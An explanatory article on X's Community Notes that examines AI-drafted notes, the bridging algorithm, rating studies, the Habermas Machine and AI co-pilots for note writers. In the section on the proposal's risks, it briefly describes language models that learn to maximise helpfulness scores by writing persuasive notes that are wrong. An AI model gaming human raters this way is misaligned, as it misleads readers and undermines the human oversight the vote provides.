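# AI drafts, human ratings: where AI should assist writers, raters and note matching

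## How Community Notes works, and the proposal to keep only the rating human

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Users propose short notes, with sources, on posts they think are misleading, and other users rate the notes. An algorithm then uses the ratings to select which notes appear beneath the post for everyone. The company launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Meta has since brought the same approach to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. YouTube and TikTok have tested their own versions.

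For more than four years, people did all of this work. Since September 2025, language models, the technology behind chatbots such as X's own Grok, have also written notes, and now write a large share of them. People still do all the rating. This is the fullest test so far of the idea that machines can draft while humans judge. Someone also has to choose which posts deserve a note, weed out bad drafts, check sources before voting, and decide when an old note fits a new post. AI could take on some or all of these jobs, but the case for using it differs from one job to the next.

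### From post to published note

Contributors can write a note on any post, whether or not anyone has requested one. Any user can request a note, and if enough people do so for the same post, the system notifies "top writers", the contributors whose past notes have done best. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), a study of the programme's first four years, describes this step and most of the later ones. To qualify as a top writer, a contributor must have at least ten more notes that raters approved than notes they rejected, and the difference must equal at least 4% of all the notes the contributor has written. In June 2026 only 3.5% of active human writers qualified, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), an account by the team that runs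 the system.

Becoming a contributor takes six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can only rate notes. Their rating score rises when their verdict on a note matches the status it eventually gets, and falls when it does not. They can start writing notes when their score reaches 5. Human authors have therefore judged other people's notes before they publish their own.

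X's developer guide limits a note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. The note's author also states whether the post is misleading.

Other contributors then mark the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". These raters are volunteers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) observed in *Birdwatch* that most ratings during the pilot came from people who came across a note while using Twitter normally. A post with a small audience therefore tends to attract few ratings.

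From the ratings the algorithm gives each note one of three statuses:

- **Helpful status** ("Currently Rated Helpful", or CRH, in X's terms) puts the note beneath the post, where all users see it.
- **Not Helpful status** ("Currently Rated Not Helpful", or CRNH) means that raters have rejected the note.
- **Needs More Ratings** covers every note that has reached neither verdict. Contributors can see it and rate it; the public cannot.

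X refits its scoring model every hour. A note that passes stays in preview briefly before it appears, and its status can change until it locks two weeks after the note's creation. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports these details, along with the figures that explain why X wanted help from AI. Only about 9% of notes reach Helpful status, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post, when most misleading posts are well past their peak audience.

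People disagree about the cause. Miller and colleagues point to the effort of writing notes, which limits how many there are and how soon they arrive. Laprevotte argues that selection is now the main bottleneck, because models already write notes quickly and the notes then wait for votes. If that is right, faster drafting alone would help little, and much of AI's value depends on how well it helps raters.

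### The bridging algorithm

The simplest way to count ratings would be to publish whatever most raters like. An early version of Birdwatch came close to that: it recommended a note once 84% of its ratings were helpful. The trouble is that contributors do not rate neutrally. They tend to mark down notes from the other political side, as Mohammadi and colleagues recount, so a large or well-organised camp could push its own notes over the line. Wojcik and colleagues, then at Twitter, replaced the count with a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes liked by raters who usually disagree. At its core is one equation, which predicts the rating that rater u will give to note n:

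r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- **r** is the predicted rating, on a scale where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0.
- **μ** is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- **i_u** is the generosity of this particular rater, compared with the rest.
- **f_u** and **f_n** are the viewpoints of the rater and of the note, each a single number on a shared axis. Their product is positive when rater and note sit on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they sit on opposite sides.
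- **i_n** is whatever remains: the part of the note's ratings that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. This is the note's helpfulness score.

The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no information about who leans left or right, and finds the numbers that best reproduce those ratings. Raters end up near each other on the axis if they judge the same notes alike and far apart if they judge them differently. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes zero as the neutral midpoint and the two sides as camps.

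The search minimises the squared gaps between actual and predicted ratings, plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (μ, i_u and i_n) and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint number. Because intercepts are penalised five times as heavily, the model explains ratings through viewpoint where possible, and a note gets a high score only for approval that viewpoint can't explain.

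To reach Helpful status, a note needs a helpfulness score i_n of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint f_n between −0.5 and +0.5. Laprevotte lists further requirements, including a minimum surplus of helpful over not helpful ratings. In the 2022 design, a note that scored −0.08 or lower received Not Helpful status, and a note that scored between the two thresholds stayed at Needs More Ratings.

A small example shows the rule at work, leaving the penalties aside. Take four raters who all have a baseline μ + i_u of 0.5. Two of them sit at f_u = −1 and two at f_u = +1. Suppose the first pair gives a note 1 and the second pair gives it 0. The model then has to satisfy two equations:

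0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding them gives i_n = 0, and subtracting them gives f_n = −0.5. The note fails both tests because its score is far below 0.40 and its viewpoint is at the limit rather than inside it. Half the raters thought the note was helpful, but in the model, shared viewpoint accounts for all of their approval.

Now suppose all four raters give the note a 1. Both equations equal 1, so i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, and the note passes. If the second pair had answered "somewhat helpful" instead, the score would have been 0.25, which is too low to pass.

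The difference from ordinary voting is clearest with a lopsided crowd. Put nine raters at −1 who all give the note 1, and a single rater at +1 who gives it 0. Now 90% of the ratings are helpful, which satisfies the old 84% rule. The two equations are the same as in the first case, however, and so is the result, i_n = 0. Extra votes from one camp add nothing. (In the real system the penalties also pull the score of a note with few ratings towards zero, so four votes would never suffice; about ten is the practical minimum.)

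Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users who were not contributors. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The team used that survey to pick its algorithm, so the 41% figure may overstate the effect. In a new survey of the chosen method in April 2022, the reduction was 26%.

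Still, the score measures agreement, not truth. Wojcik and colleagues themselves warned that large groups may rate a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe. Bridging protects against this only when the two camps believe different things, so an error that both find plausible can pass.

The algorithm also measures only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and added a second axis. The first axis matched left and right in politics. The second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of the first and improved predictions of ratings that had been left out of the fitting. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the midpoint of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Andreou and Sirivianos concede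 that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But the current system treats two people who share a party as like-minded even if they differ sharply over whether to believe a health agency, so their agreement on a note counts little towards publishing it.

### The proposal: open the writing, keep the vote

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposes that both people and language models submit notes to a single pool, but that only people rate them. Every note goes to the same raters and through the same bridging algorithm. Three of the paper's nine authors (Brad Miller, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter) worked on Community Notes at X, so it can be read as a plan as well as an argument.

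A model could do an author's whole job, from picking posts that are likely to spread, likely to mislead, or already the subject of user complaints, to searching for evidence, weighing conflicting sources, and writing the note. Li and colleagues still want human authors to stay. They expect people to remain better at niche subjects, at breaking news, where information is scarce and changes by the hour, and at sensing how readers will take a post. People can also write on topics that the models overlook and invent new uses for the system. For example, contributors began using notes to flag scams and to credit the original creators of copied posts.

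The plan depends on a claim about trust. Professional fact-checking is slow and small in scale, and large parts of the public distrust it. According to Li and colleagues, Community Notes earned trust by moving the verdict from a central authority to a varied crowd. They write that trust stems "not from who drafts the notes, but from who evaluates them". If so, changing who drafts the notes shouldn't reduce trust as long as the crowd still rates them. They offer this claim about trust as a premise, and the paper contains no experiment that tests it.

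They expect this arrangement to deliver notes in real time and to cover the many minor misleading claims that human writers never get to. They expect quality to rise because human and machine notes compete for the same votes, and because models are good at combining widely available information while people bring local and specialist knowledge. They also expect human oversight to survive, because no note can appear without passing the vote.

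Li and colleagues also name four risks. Models that learn to maximise helpfulness scores may write polished notes that persuade raters but are wrong. Human writers may lose motivation once machines produce well-researched notes in bulk. Notes may converge on one bland style, inoffensive enough to satisfy both camps. And there may be more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

Persuasive errors and overloaded raters are the most serious of these for the proposal, because both weaken the human vote that is supposed to make people trust the notes. Although losing discouraged authors also hurts the system, there is no reason to have human raters if they skim the notes or can't tell whether a citation is sound.

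Most of the proposed remedies add more AI. A co-pilot would help a human author research, draft or polish a note. Rater assistance would give raters a source check, or a debate between two models over the note's merits, before they vote. Note matching would attach an approved note to other posts that make the same claim, so raters wouldn't have to judge it again. A prescreening layer would group near-identical drafts and show raters only a varied few. Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) would train the writing model on the ratings. The proposal keeps the vote human, but software would affect what raters see and what they know when they vote.

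### From pilot to practice

X announced the pilot on 1 July 2025 under the motto "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge.", in a post that The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reproduces. Outside developers could use Grok or any other model to build an AI writer, an automated account that researches and proposes notes. Each AI writer would first write unpublished practice notes, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025), and X would deploy it only if the company found those notes helpful. The accounts could propose notes but not rate them, as Analytics India Magazine reported. AI writers therefore skip the period of rating notes that every human author must complete before writing them.

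Community Notes admitted its first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Miller and colleagues describe the entry test, in which software checks a candidate's 50 most recent notes. Nearly all the links must work, almost none of the text can look abusive, and enough of the notes must score well with a model that predicts whether raters will find them helpful. After a writer is admitted, purple text on the rating form marks its notes as AI-generated.

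AI note writing grew slowly at first and then quickly. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). In June 2026, a single AI writer, the Community Writer built by X's Community Notes team, proposed 41% of all notes.

X introduced a second format, the Collaborative Note, on 5 February 2026. When a contributor requests a note, Grok writes a draft, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. The system reviews their input and decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. At first, only top writers could start a Collaborative Note, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). The format was still a pilot in June 2026.

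Experience since then has somewhat weakened the premise that authorship does not matter. Raters can reject a note, but they cannot vote for one that nobody wrote, so whoever drafts the notes helps decide which claims get checked. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* complains that power over notes is passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", whose bots favour certain languages and topics. But Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years and built an AI writer for the 2026 US midterms, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

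Miller and colleagues reply in part that their Community Writer uses the same public interface, entry test and quota as any outsider's bot, and takes no part in the vote. X also publishes the scoring code and the data, so outsiders can check the results. People can still write notes on posts the bots miss, and in June 2026, 30% of the posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal. These human authors are a real safeguard as long as enough of them stay. Even so, one company now owns the platform, maintains the scoring algorithm and operates the most prolific author, a more concentrated arrangement than the open ecosystem Li and colleagues had in mind.

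### Six ways to divide the work

The proposal and X's experiments give six workflows in total. People vote in all of them, but the steps before the vote differ considerably. A human author's note goes straight to raters, while an AI writer's draft usually has to pass several models first. Such a pre-vote filter is a model or rule that decides which posts get drafts and which drafts raters see, so it can block a note before anyone has read it. Reused notes raise a different problem, because raters approved the text under a different post.

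| Workflow | Who drafts | Who filters before the vote | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | A contributor | Nobody; the author must have earned the right to write by rating | Raters, through the bridging algorithm |
| AI writer | A model | Software: the operator's own filters, plus X's entry test and quota | Raters, through the bridging algorithm |
| Co-pilot | A contributor, with a model's help | The contributor, who chooses what to keep and submit | Raters, through the bridging algorithm |
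| Joint draft (Collaborative Note) | Grok, at a contributor's request, with revisions from ratings and suggestions | The system, which accepts or drops each new version | Raters, through the bridging algorithm |
| Assisted rater | A contributor or a model | The same as for any note from that author | Raters, after seeing a model's source check, critique or debate |
| Reused note | The original author; a model may adapt the text | A matching model, which picks the new posts | Raters for the original note; for the match, a model, unless raters get a separate vote on it |

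## Models that write the whole note

An AI writer picks the post, finds the evidence and writes the text, which leaves people the least to do before the vote. Raters see only the finished note. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) published the code and prompts of one AI account and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Both also worked on the 2025 proposal, so they were not neutral about the idea, but X's public data lets others check their results.

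### One AI writer, step by step

Their program takes each post through six steps:

1. It retrieves a post from the feed that X supplies to AI writers. At the time, the feed held only posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading. The program collects the text, the time of posting, any images or video thumbnails, and the content of any post that this one quotes or answers.
2. Grok 4 Fast, a model that can search both the web and X, looks up the author, the thread and the top replies, and summarises how other people understand the post. It then gathers sources that support or contradict the claim. Li and Bakker instruct it to include outlets from the left, centre and right.
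3. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the post and the research. It has three options: write a note, decide that the post needs none, or decide that the evidence is too thin. Li and Bakker tell it to write nothing when in doubt. It judged that 29.0% of the posts needed no note, and it lacked evidence on another 6.9%.
4. The same model drafts the note, using only the evidence from step 2 and keeping to X's rules on length and links.
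5. Software checks the links, the length and the tone. For tone it uses ClaimOpinion, the prediction model from X's entry test, which looks for notes that address the claim without adding opinion.
6. The program submits the note for rating.

The program never reads the other notes on a post, so its drafts are independent of the human ones. Li and Bakker separated research from writing so they could trace how the program found and used its evidence.

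Nathan Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes a similar chain behind the first AI note to reach Helpful status. One model searches the web, another writes the note, and a further check opens the linked page to see whether it supports the text, because models often make up links. Young also had to correct the bot's tendency to write that an event had not happened when its few search results didn't mention it. In one of Young's examples, a bad draft called rumours of Donald Trump's death false. The better version said only that Trump had been seen golfing on a given date, and linked to the report.

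In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI writer for health posts that produced a note in under two minutes on average.

### How raters judged the notes

Between 1 November 2025 and 31 January 2026, Li and Bakker's program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, though about half of the posts got no human note. In total, 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings.

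The main analysis treats each rating as one observation, on the bridging algorithm's scale from 0 to 1. It allows for the generosity of each rater, for differences between individual notes, and for the rater's viewpoint f_u. Negative values of f_u correspond roughly to the political left and positive values to the right. For a rater at the midpoint, the human notes had an expected rating of 0.785, and the AI notes scored 0.104 higher. Away from the midpoint the advantage follows a curve:

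AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 f_u − 0.190 f_u²

At f_u = −0.5 the advantage is still 0.100, but at f_u = +0.5 it is only 0.013. The curve crosses zero near −1.0 on the left and +0.55 on the right, and beyond those points human notes have the advantage. A curve this simple is only a rough guide at the ends of the scale, but plain averages also show the smallest gain on the right. Among right-leaning raters, 73.1% of ratings on AI notes were "helpful", against 67.5% on human notes. The figures were 79.6% and 68.1% among left-leaning raters, and 89.6% and 76.8% among neutral raters. The bridging algorithm rewards approval from both sides, so a gain that comes mostly from the centre and left probably improves a note's chances less than the headline figure suggests.

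The lead also narrows when the same person judges both notes. Li and Bakker found 21,978 cases in which one rater had rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of them, the rater gave both notes the same rating. The AI note got the higher rating in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

A further test recalculated the helpfulness scores using only "common raters", people who had rated every note on a given post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs for Helpful status. With so few ratings left, only 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes reached that threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

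Raters' tags suggest why they liked the AI notes. Raters praised the sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings of AI notes, against 51.2% for human notes. They called the notes argumentative or biased in 15.4% of critical ratings of AI notes, against 22.3% for human notes. The AI notes cited Reuters nearly five times as often, while human authors more often linked to other posts on X. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the preference, since critical raters chose the tag "incorrect" about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%).

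The AI advantage also varied by subject. It was largest on health (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where good sources are plentiful. On posts about AI-generated content it was 0.031, too small to distinguish from zero. The program had no reverse image search and no tool for detecting AI-made images.

These gains are modest compared with laboratory results. Fu and colleagues report that their health notes beat human ones in 89.6% of comparisons, but GPT-4.1 was the judge, and raters on X had already rejected half of the human notes in the test. Li and Bakker's raters chose the AI note 54.4% of the time when they had a preference.

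### Why fewer of the AI notes appeared

Despite their better ratings, the AI notes were less likely to be shown to the public. Only 13.07% reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The AI notes were also less likely to be rejected, with 1.12% ending in Not Helpful status, compared with 4.13% of the human notes.

Timing is the main reason for the lower Helpful rate. A person could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts that received both human and AI notes, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. An earlier note is visible for longer and in a better position, so it collects more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22. Because the algorithm's penalties affect notes with few ratings most, a late note can miss Helpful status even if raters like it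 just as much as an earlier one.

Li and Bakker checked this by comparing AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. The two groups received similar numbers of ratings, and 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes reached Helpful status. Among all notes with at least 30 ratings, the figures were 27.9% and 27.0%. Neither difference is statistically significant. AI and human notes seem to do about equally well when written at similar times, though the timed comparison covers only 190 AI notes and could miss a moderate difference. In a separate comparison that gave every post the same weight, the AI note had the higher helpfulness score in 46.4% of pairings.

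So the raw rates are a poor measure of how well the program writes, but they describe what the public saw. The delay came from X's rules about which posts AI writers could work on, and X has since loosened them. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers with good records can now work on posts with a single sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true. In June 2026, the median post in this feed, the broadest, was 185 minutes old, compared with 604 minutes in the most selective one. X's Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another author both proposed notes.

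### Why R Street found the opposite

R Street, a US think tank that favours light regulation, compared all the notes written on X between September 2025 and March 2026. In its data, AI notes reached Helpful status twice as often as human ones. The share depends heavily on which notes count:

| Notes compared | AI notes with Helpful status | Human notes with Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: all notes in the study | 13.1% | 18.0% |
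| Li and Bakker: notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Li and Bakker: notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| R Street: all notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street: only notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The choice of posts probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time on Li and Bakker's posts but only 8.9% of the time across X. People can write about any post, including those that too few users see for a note to collect the ten or so ratings it needs, while AI writers start from posts that other users have already questioned. Comparing AI writers with the platform-wide average therefore gives them credit for working on more promising posts. For example, Li and Bakker's program had a higher Helpful rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, but a lower rate than the combined rate of the people who wrote on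 the same posts.

The totals also contain different kinds of notes. In 17.6% of the human notes that R Street counted, the author argued that the post was *not* misleading. AI writers cannot submit such notes. R Street also divides by every note written, including the roughly 8% that were too new to have a status.

The studies also counted different AI writers. Li and Bakker tested a single research program, while R Street pooled 24 accounts, seven of which had written more than 2,000 notes each. R Street's pool is weighted towards successful writers because X lets AI writers with better records submit more notes. Under the rules that Miller and colleagues describe, a writer with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% rate can submit 500. Quality also varies a lot among people. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) lists an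 AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle with 174 Helpful notes out of 1,143, or 15%, and a human writer with 53 out of 69, or 77%.

The human group may include some bots, because R Street identifies AI writers by their registration with X's official interface. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) mentions an account outside that interface that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, all warning about deceptive websites. R Street's method would count such an account as human. The effect on the comparison is probably small. If 30,000 of the human notes came from bots and none of those reached Helpful status, removing them would raise the human rate only from 8.9% to 9.7%.

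R Street's preferred measure is the "verdict success rate", which leaves out every unresolved note:

verdict success rate = Helpful notes ÷ (Helpful notes + Not Helpful notes)

This gives 88.8% for AI writers (5,673 ÷ 6,391) and 68.5% for human writers (35,118 ÷ 51,248). R Street reasons that a note without enough ratings has not failed, so counting it as a failure understates its quality.

Leaving out notes that nobody has looked at is reasonable, but they are a minority of the notes the measure drops. About 22,500 of the AI notes stood at Needs More Ratings. According to R Street, 7,040 of these lacked ratings. The algorithm had blocked the other 15,500 or so, almost half of all the notes the AI writers produced, because their ratings split along political lines. A note that only one camp likes has failed the test the bridging algorithm was built to apply. If those notes count as failures,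 the AI success rate falls from 88.8% to about 26%. R Street gives no matching breakdown for human notes, so AI and human writers can't be compared on the corrected measure.

On Li and Bakker's data, the measure would give the AI writer about 92% and the human writers about 81%, even though the human notes were published, and so shown to readers, more often. The measure reflects how seldom raters reject AI notes outright. An operator can also raise the figure without writing better notes, by deleting drafts that are doing badly before they receive Not Helpful status, as the Community Writer now does.

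R Street estimates that rating the 7,040 neglected notes would make another 6,193 visible to the public. This assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful, so they may already have judged some of the neglected notes unhelpful.

### Where AI writers go wrong

Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes is that the post didn't need one. In Li and Bakker's study, 36.6% of critical ratings on AI notes carried the tag "not needed", compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. R Street found the same pattern across X, where the tag appeared in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes.

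Often the AI writer treated a joke, satire or an opinion as a statement of fact, so its note could be entirely accurate and still be of no use to the reader. R Street describes a note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that used the character for a joke. Another AI note established that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there.

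Li and Bakker had tried to prevent this. Their program checked whether the author ran a parody account, read the replies to see whether people were laughing, and was instructed to write nothing when unsure. Young added a filter for sarcasm and rhetorical questions after the bot produced too many poor notes. Such measures help, but Li and Bakker's figures already reflect the checks in their program.

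AI writers can do well when they recognise satire and still do badly when they miss it. In R Street's topic figures, AI notes on satire and jokes reached Helpful status 25.9% of the time, compared with 6.6% for human notes. But R Street sorted notes by the words in the note, not by the content of the post. An AI note containing the words "this is satire" therefore lands in that category, while one that corrects a joke as if it were a serious claim may not.

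Unneeded notes take up volunteers' time. Raters applied the tag to AI notes 277,282 times during the seven months R Street studied. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, that is about 6,900 hours.

A more cautious program would waste less of that time, but it would also miss posts that deserved a note. Among the posts that Li and Bakker's program skipped, 7.8% of those it had classified as fine later received a human note that reached Helpful status, as did 12.2% of those for which it had found too little evidence. Of the posts skipped for lack of evidence, people wrote notes on 94% of those about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content, which suggests that the program's search tools were often at fault.

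AI writers also make factual errors. CJR found bot-written notes that seemed not to account for Trump serving a second term. Raters stopped these notes from being published. They also never approved a note by Zesty Walnut Grackle that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of the October 2025 "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted. Contributors have to see a draft to rate it, so a false one can do damage before the vote is over, and AI writers produce far more drafts than any person.

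### Which posts each side covers

A slight difference in quality between AI and human notes matters less if no person would have written a note at all. Miller and colleagues found that, of the posts that had a Helpful note in June 2026, 42% had proposed notes only from AI writers, 30% only from people, and 28% from both.

Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but perhaps no human author noticed the others, or an author gave up because a bot had already written a note. Counts of notes cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters because AI has clearly added a note that would otherwise be missing only if no human author noticed the post. Miller and colleagues do report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

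People are still needed for the other part. AI writers had no Helpful note on 41% of the posts. They had proposed nothing on 30%, and on the other 11% an AI writer had proposed a note but only a human note was rated Helpful. Some of the gap comes from access, since even the broadest feed that X gives to AI writers contained only 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote Helpful notes. The rest reflects what people are good at. Miller and colleagues' account of where human notes do well largely confirms the expectations in the 2025 proposal.

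Li and Bakker's program also covered different kinds of posts than human authors did. Videos made up 49.1% of the posts that only the program covered, compared with 26.4% of a sample of posts that only people had covered. Conspiracy theories and AI-generated content were also several times more common among the posts only the program covered. Part of this difference may come from what users flag, since the program could choose only from the feed of flagged posts.

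### The Habermas Machine: drafting for agreement

An earlier experiment tried a similar division of labour on political opinions, where there is often no fact to check. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a system at Google DeepMind to write statements that a divided group could endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who studied how people reach agreement through communication. Michiel Bakker later co-wrote the Community Notes field study.

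Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the group votes again.

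The members therefore do more than raters on X, because they supply the opinions and criticisms that the joint text is based on, but they never write the text itself.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI statements to ones written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI statements at just over 56%, a moderate margin. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process than before it.

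The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The simulated election, which predicted the vote and discarded weak drafts, contributed most to people's approval, more than the drafting itself. The initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, but the statements revised after the round of criticism gave minority views more than their share.

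Critics have questioned both the result and the goal. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices built into its ranking method and training. The same doubt applies to the ratings on X, where raters can see which notes come from AI. Neither Li and Bakker nor R Street could measure how much that label affects raters' votes.

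Other objections concern what deliberation is for. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help but worries about a machine built to generate consensus. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never made consensus the goal of debate. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design narrows politics and gives people a secondary role. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas himself complained in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in April 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and appeared to be using his name for promotion.

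These objections are weaker against AI-written notes, because most readers of a fact-check want only the correction, while people in a citizens' assembly may value the discussion as much as the final statement. But accuracy is a bigger concern for notes, since a note can be wrong even if everyone approves of it. A group statement succeeds if the members endorse it, so their votes measure almost exactly what the system is supposed to achieve.

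Both systems are also limited by the work they require from participants. *Habermolt* (2026), a later project on AI-assisted deliberation, points out that a faster mediator does not reduce this work, because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its answer is to let AI representatives deliberate for them. On X, that would mean automating the ratings as well. R Street has suggested doing this with AI raters that have different political leanings and whose votes would count for less than human ones.

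## Co-pilots and joint drafts

Automating the ratings as well would leave people with almost no part in a note. A co-pilot keeps people more involved, since a person still submits the note. How much that person decides depends on which part of the job the model takes over.

### Five kinds of help

During the 2024 campaign, a post on X announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if he won re-election. A contributor who wanted to add context could get five kinds of help from a model:

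| Help | What the model does | Who controls the content | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Looks for evidence, such as court rulings on debt relief | The author, within what the search found | Read the sources, judge them and write the note |
| First draft | Writes a complete note | The model, except where the author changes the text | Check every claim and link, and notice what is missing |
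| Criticism | Raises objections to a note the author has written | The author | Decide which objections are sound, and rewrite |
| Polishing | Rewords the note without adding arguments | The author for the claims, the model for the wording | Check that the meaning is still the same |
| Merging | Combines several people's notes into one | The model, within what the notes contain | Write the original notes and rate the result |

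The amount of text a model supplies is a poor measure of its influence on a note. A source search adds no words, but an author who sees only three articles can draw only on those three. When a model writes the first draft, the author's job becomes checking it, and gaps are harder to spot than errors because the author can check a link in the draft but may never learn of a relevant ruling it left out.

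AI criticism leaves the author with the most control, because the author has already taken a position on the post and the note changes only if they rewrite it. Polishing is riskier than it looks, because writing with a model can make people's prose more uniform and even shift their opinions. Merging drafts takes the most control from individual authors, since none of them has to approve the combined text.

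### A model that argues with the author

Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) compared criticism with polishing in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*. They recruited 893 Americans (455 Democrats and 438 Republicans). Each participant saw one of 40 political posts and had ten minutes to write a note.

GPT-4 then responded to the note in one of three ways, chosen at random. It argued against the note, supported it with further arguments, or rephrased it without adding anything. Participants had seven minutes to revise their notes. Afterwards, 1,354 other people, half from each party, rated the original and revised notes for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10.

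Raters from both parties were more likely to see an improvement when the revised note closely resembled the feedback. Mohammadi and Yasseri measure this resemblance with a text-similarity score, which they treat as a sign of how far the writer engaged with the feedback. In their model, each increase of 0.1 in similarity raised the odds of a better result by these amounts:

| Feedback | Democratic raters | Republican raters |
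|---|---|---|
| Counterargument | 45% | 46% |
| Support | 44% | 25% |
| Rephrasing | 30% | 17% |

Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that counterarguments help most, as long as writers engage with them. In their account, an opposing view makes people think harder about their own position and write a more balanced note. Two people with different politics could do the same for each other, and Mohammadi and Yasseri cite an experiment in which pairs wrote more helpful notes than individuals. But a model is always available, while two people have to be free at the same time.

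The condition about engagement matters a great deal because writers used counterarguments less than the other kinds of feedback, and counterargument did worse when whole groups were compared. According to Democratic raters, notes revised after a counterargument had 47% lower odds of a better result than notes revised after rephrasing. According to Republican raters, the odds were 28% lower. Supportive feedback did not differ clearly from rephrasing. The whole-group comparison is more reliable because writers were randomly assigned a kind of feedback but chose how much of it to use. The differences between counterargument and rephrasing in the table could also be due to chance.

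The similarity score is also an imperfect measure of engagement. A writer who copied GPT-4's sentences could score higher than one who thought hard about an objection and answered it in their own words. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4's smoother prose. In one of Mohammadi and Yasseri's examples, the participant kept their original position but borrowed phrases from the counterargument, and the ratings went up.

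The experiment supports the modest conclusion that people who used the feedback tended to end up with notes that others liked better. It doesn't justify sending a counterargument to every author. It also can't show how much authors would have improved by rereading their notes without feedback, because every group received some. Mohammadi and Yasseri did not check the notes for accuracy. They also told GPT-4 to leave out links, so its objections came without sources that an author could check.

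They also told about half of the participants that a human expert had written the feedback. This made no significant difference to how much of it people used.

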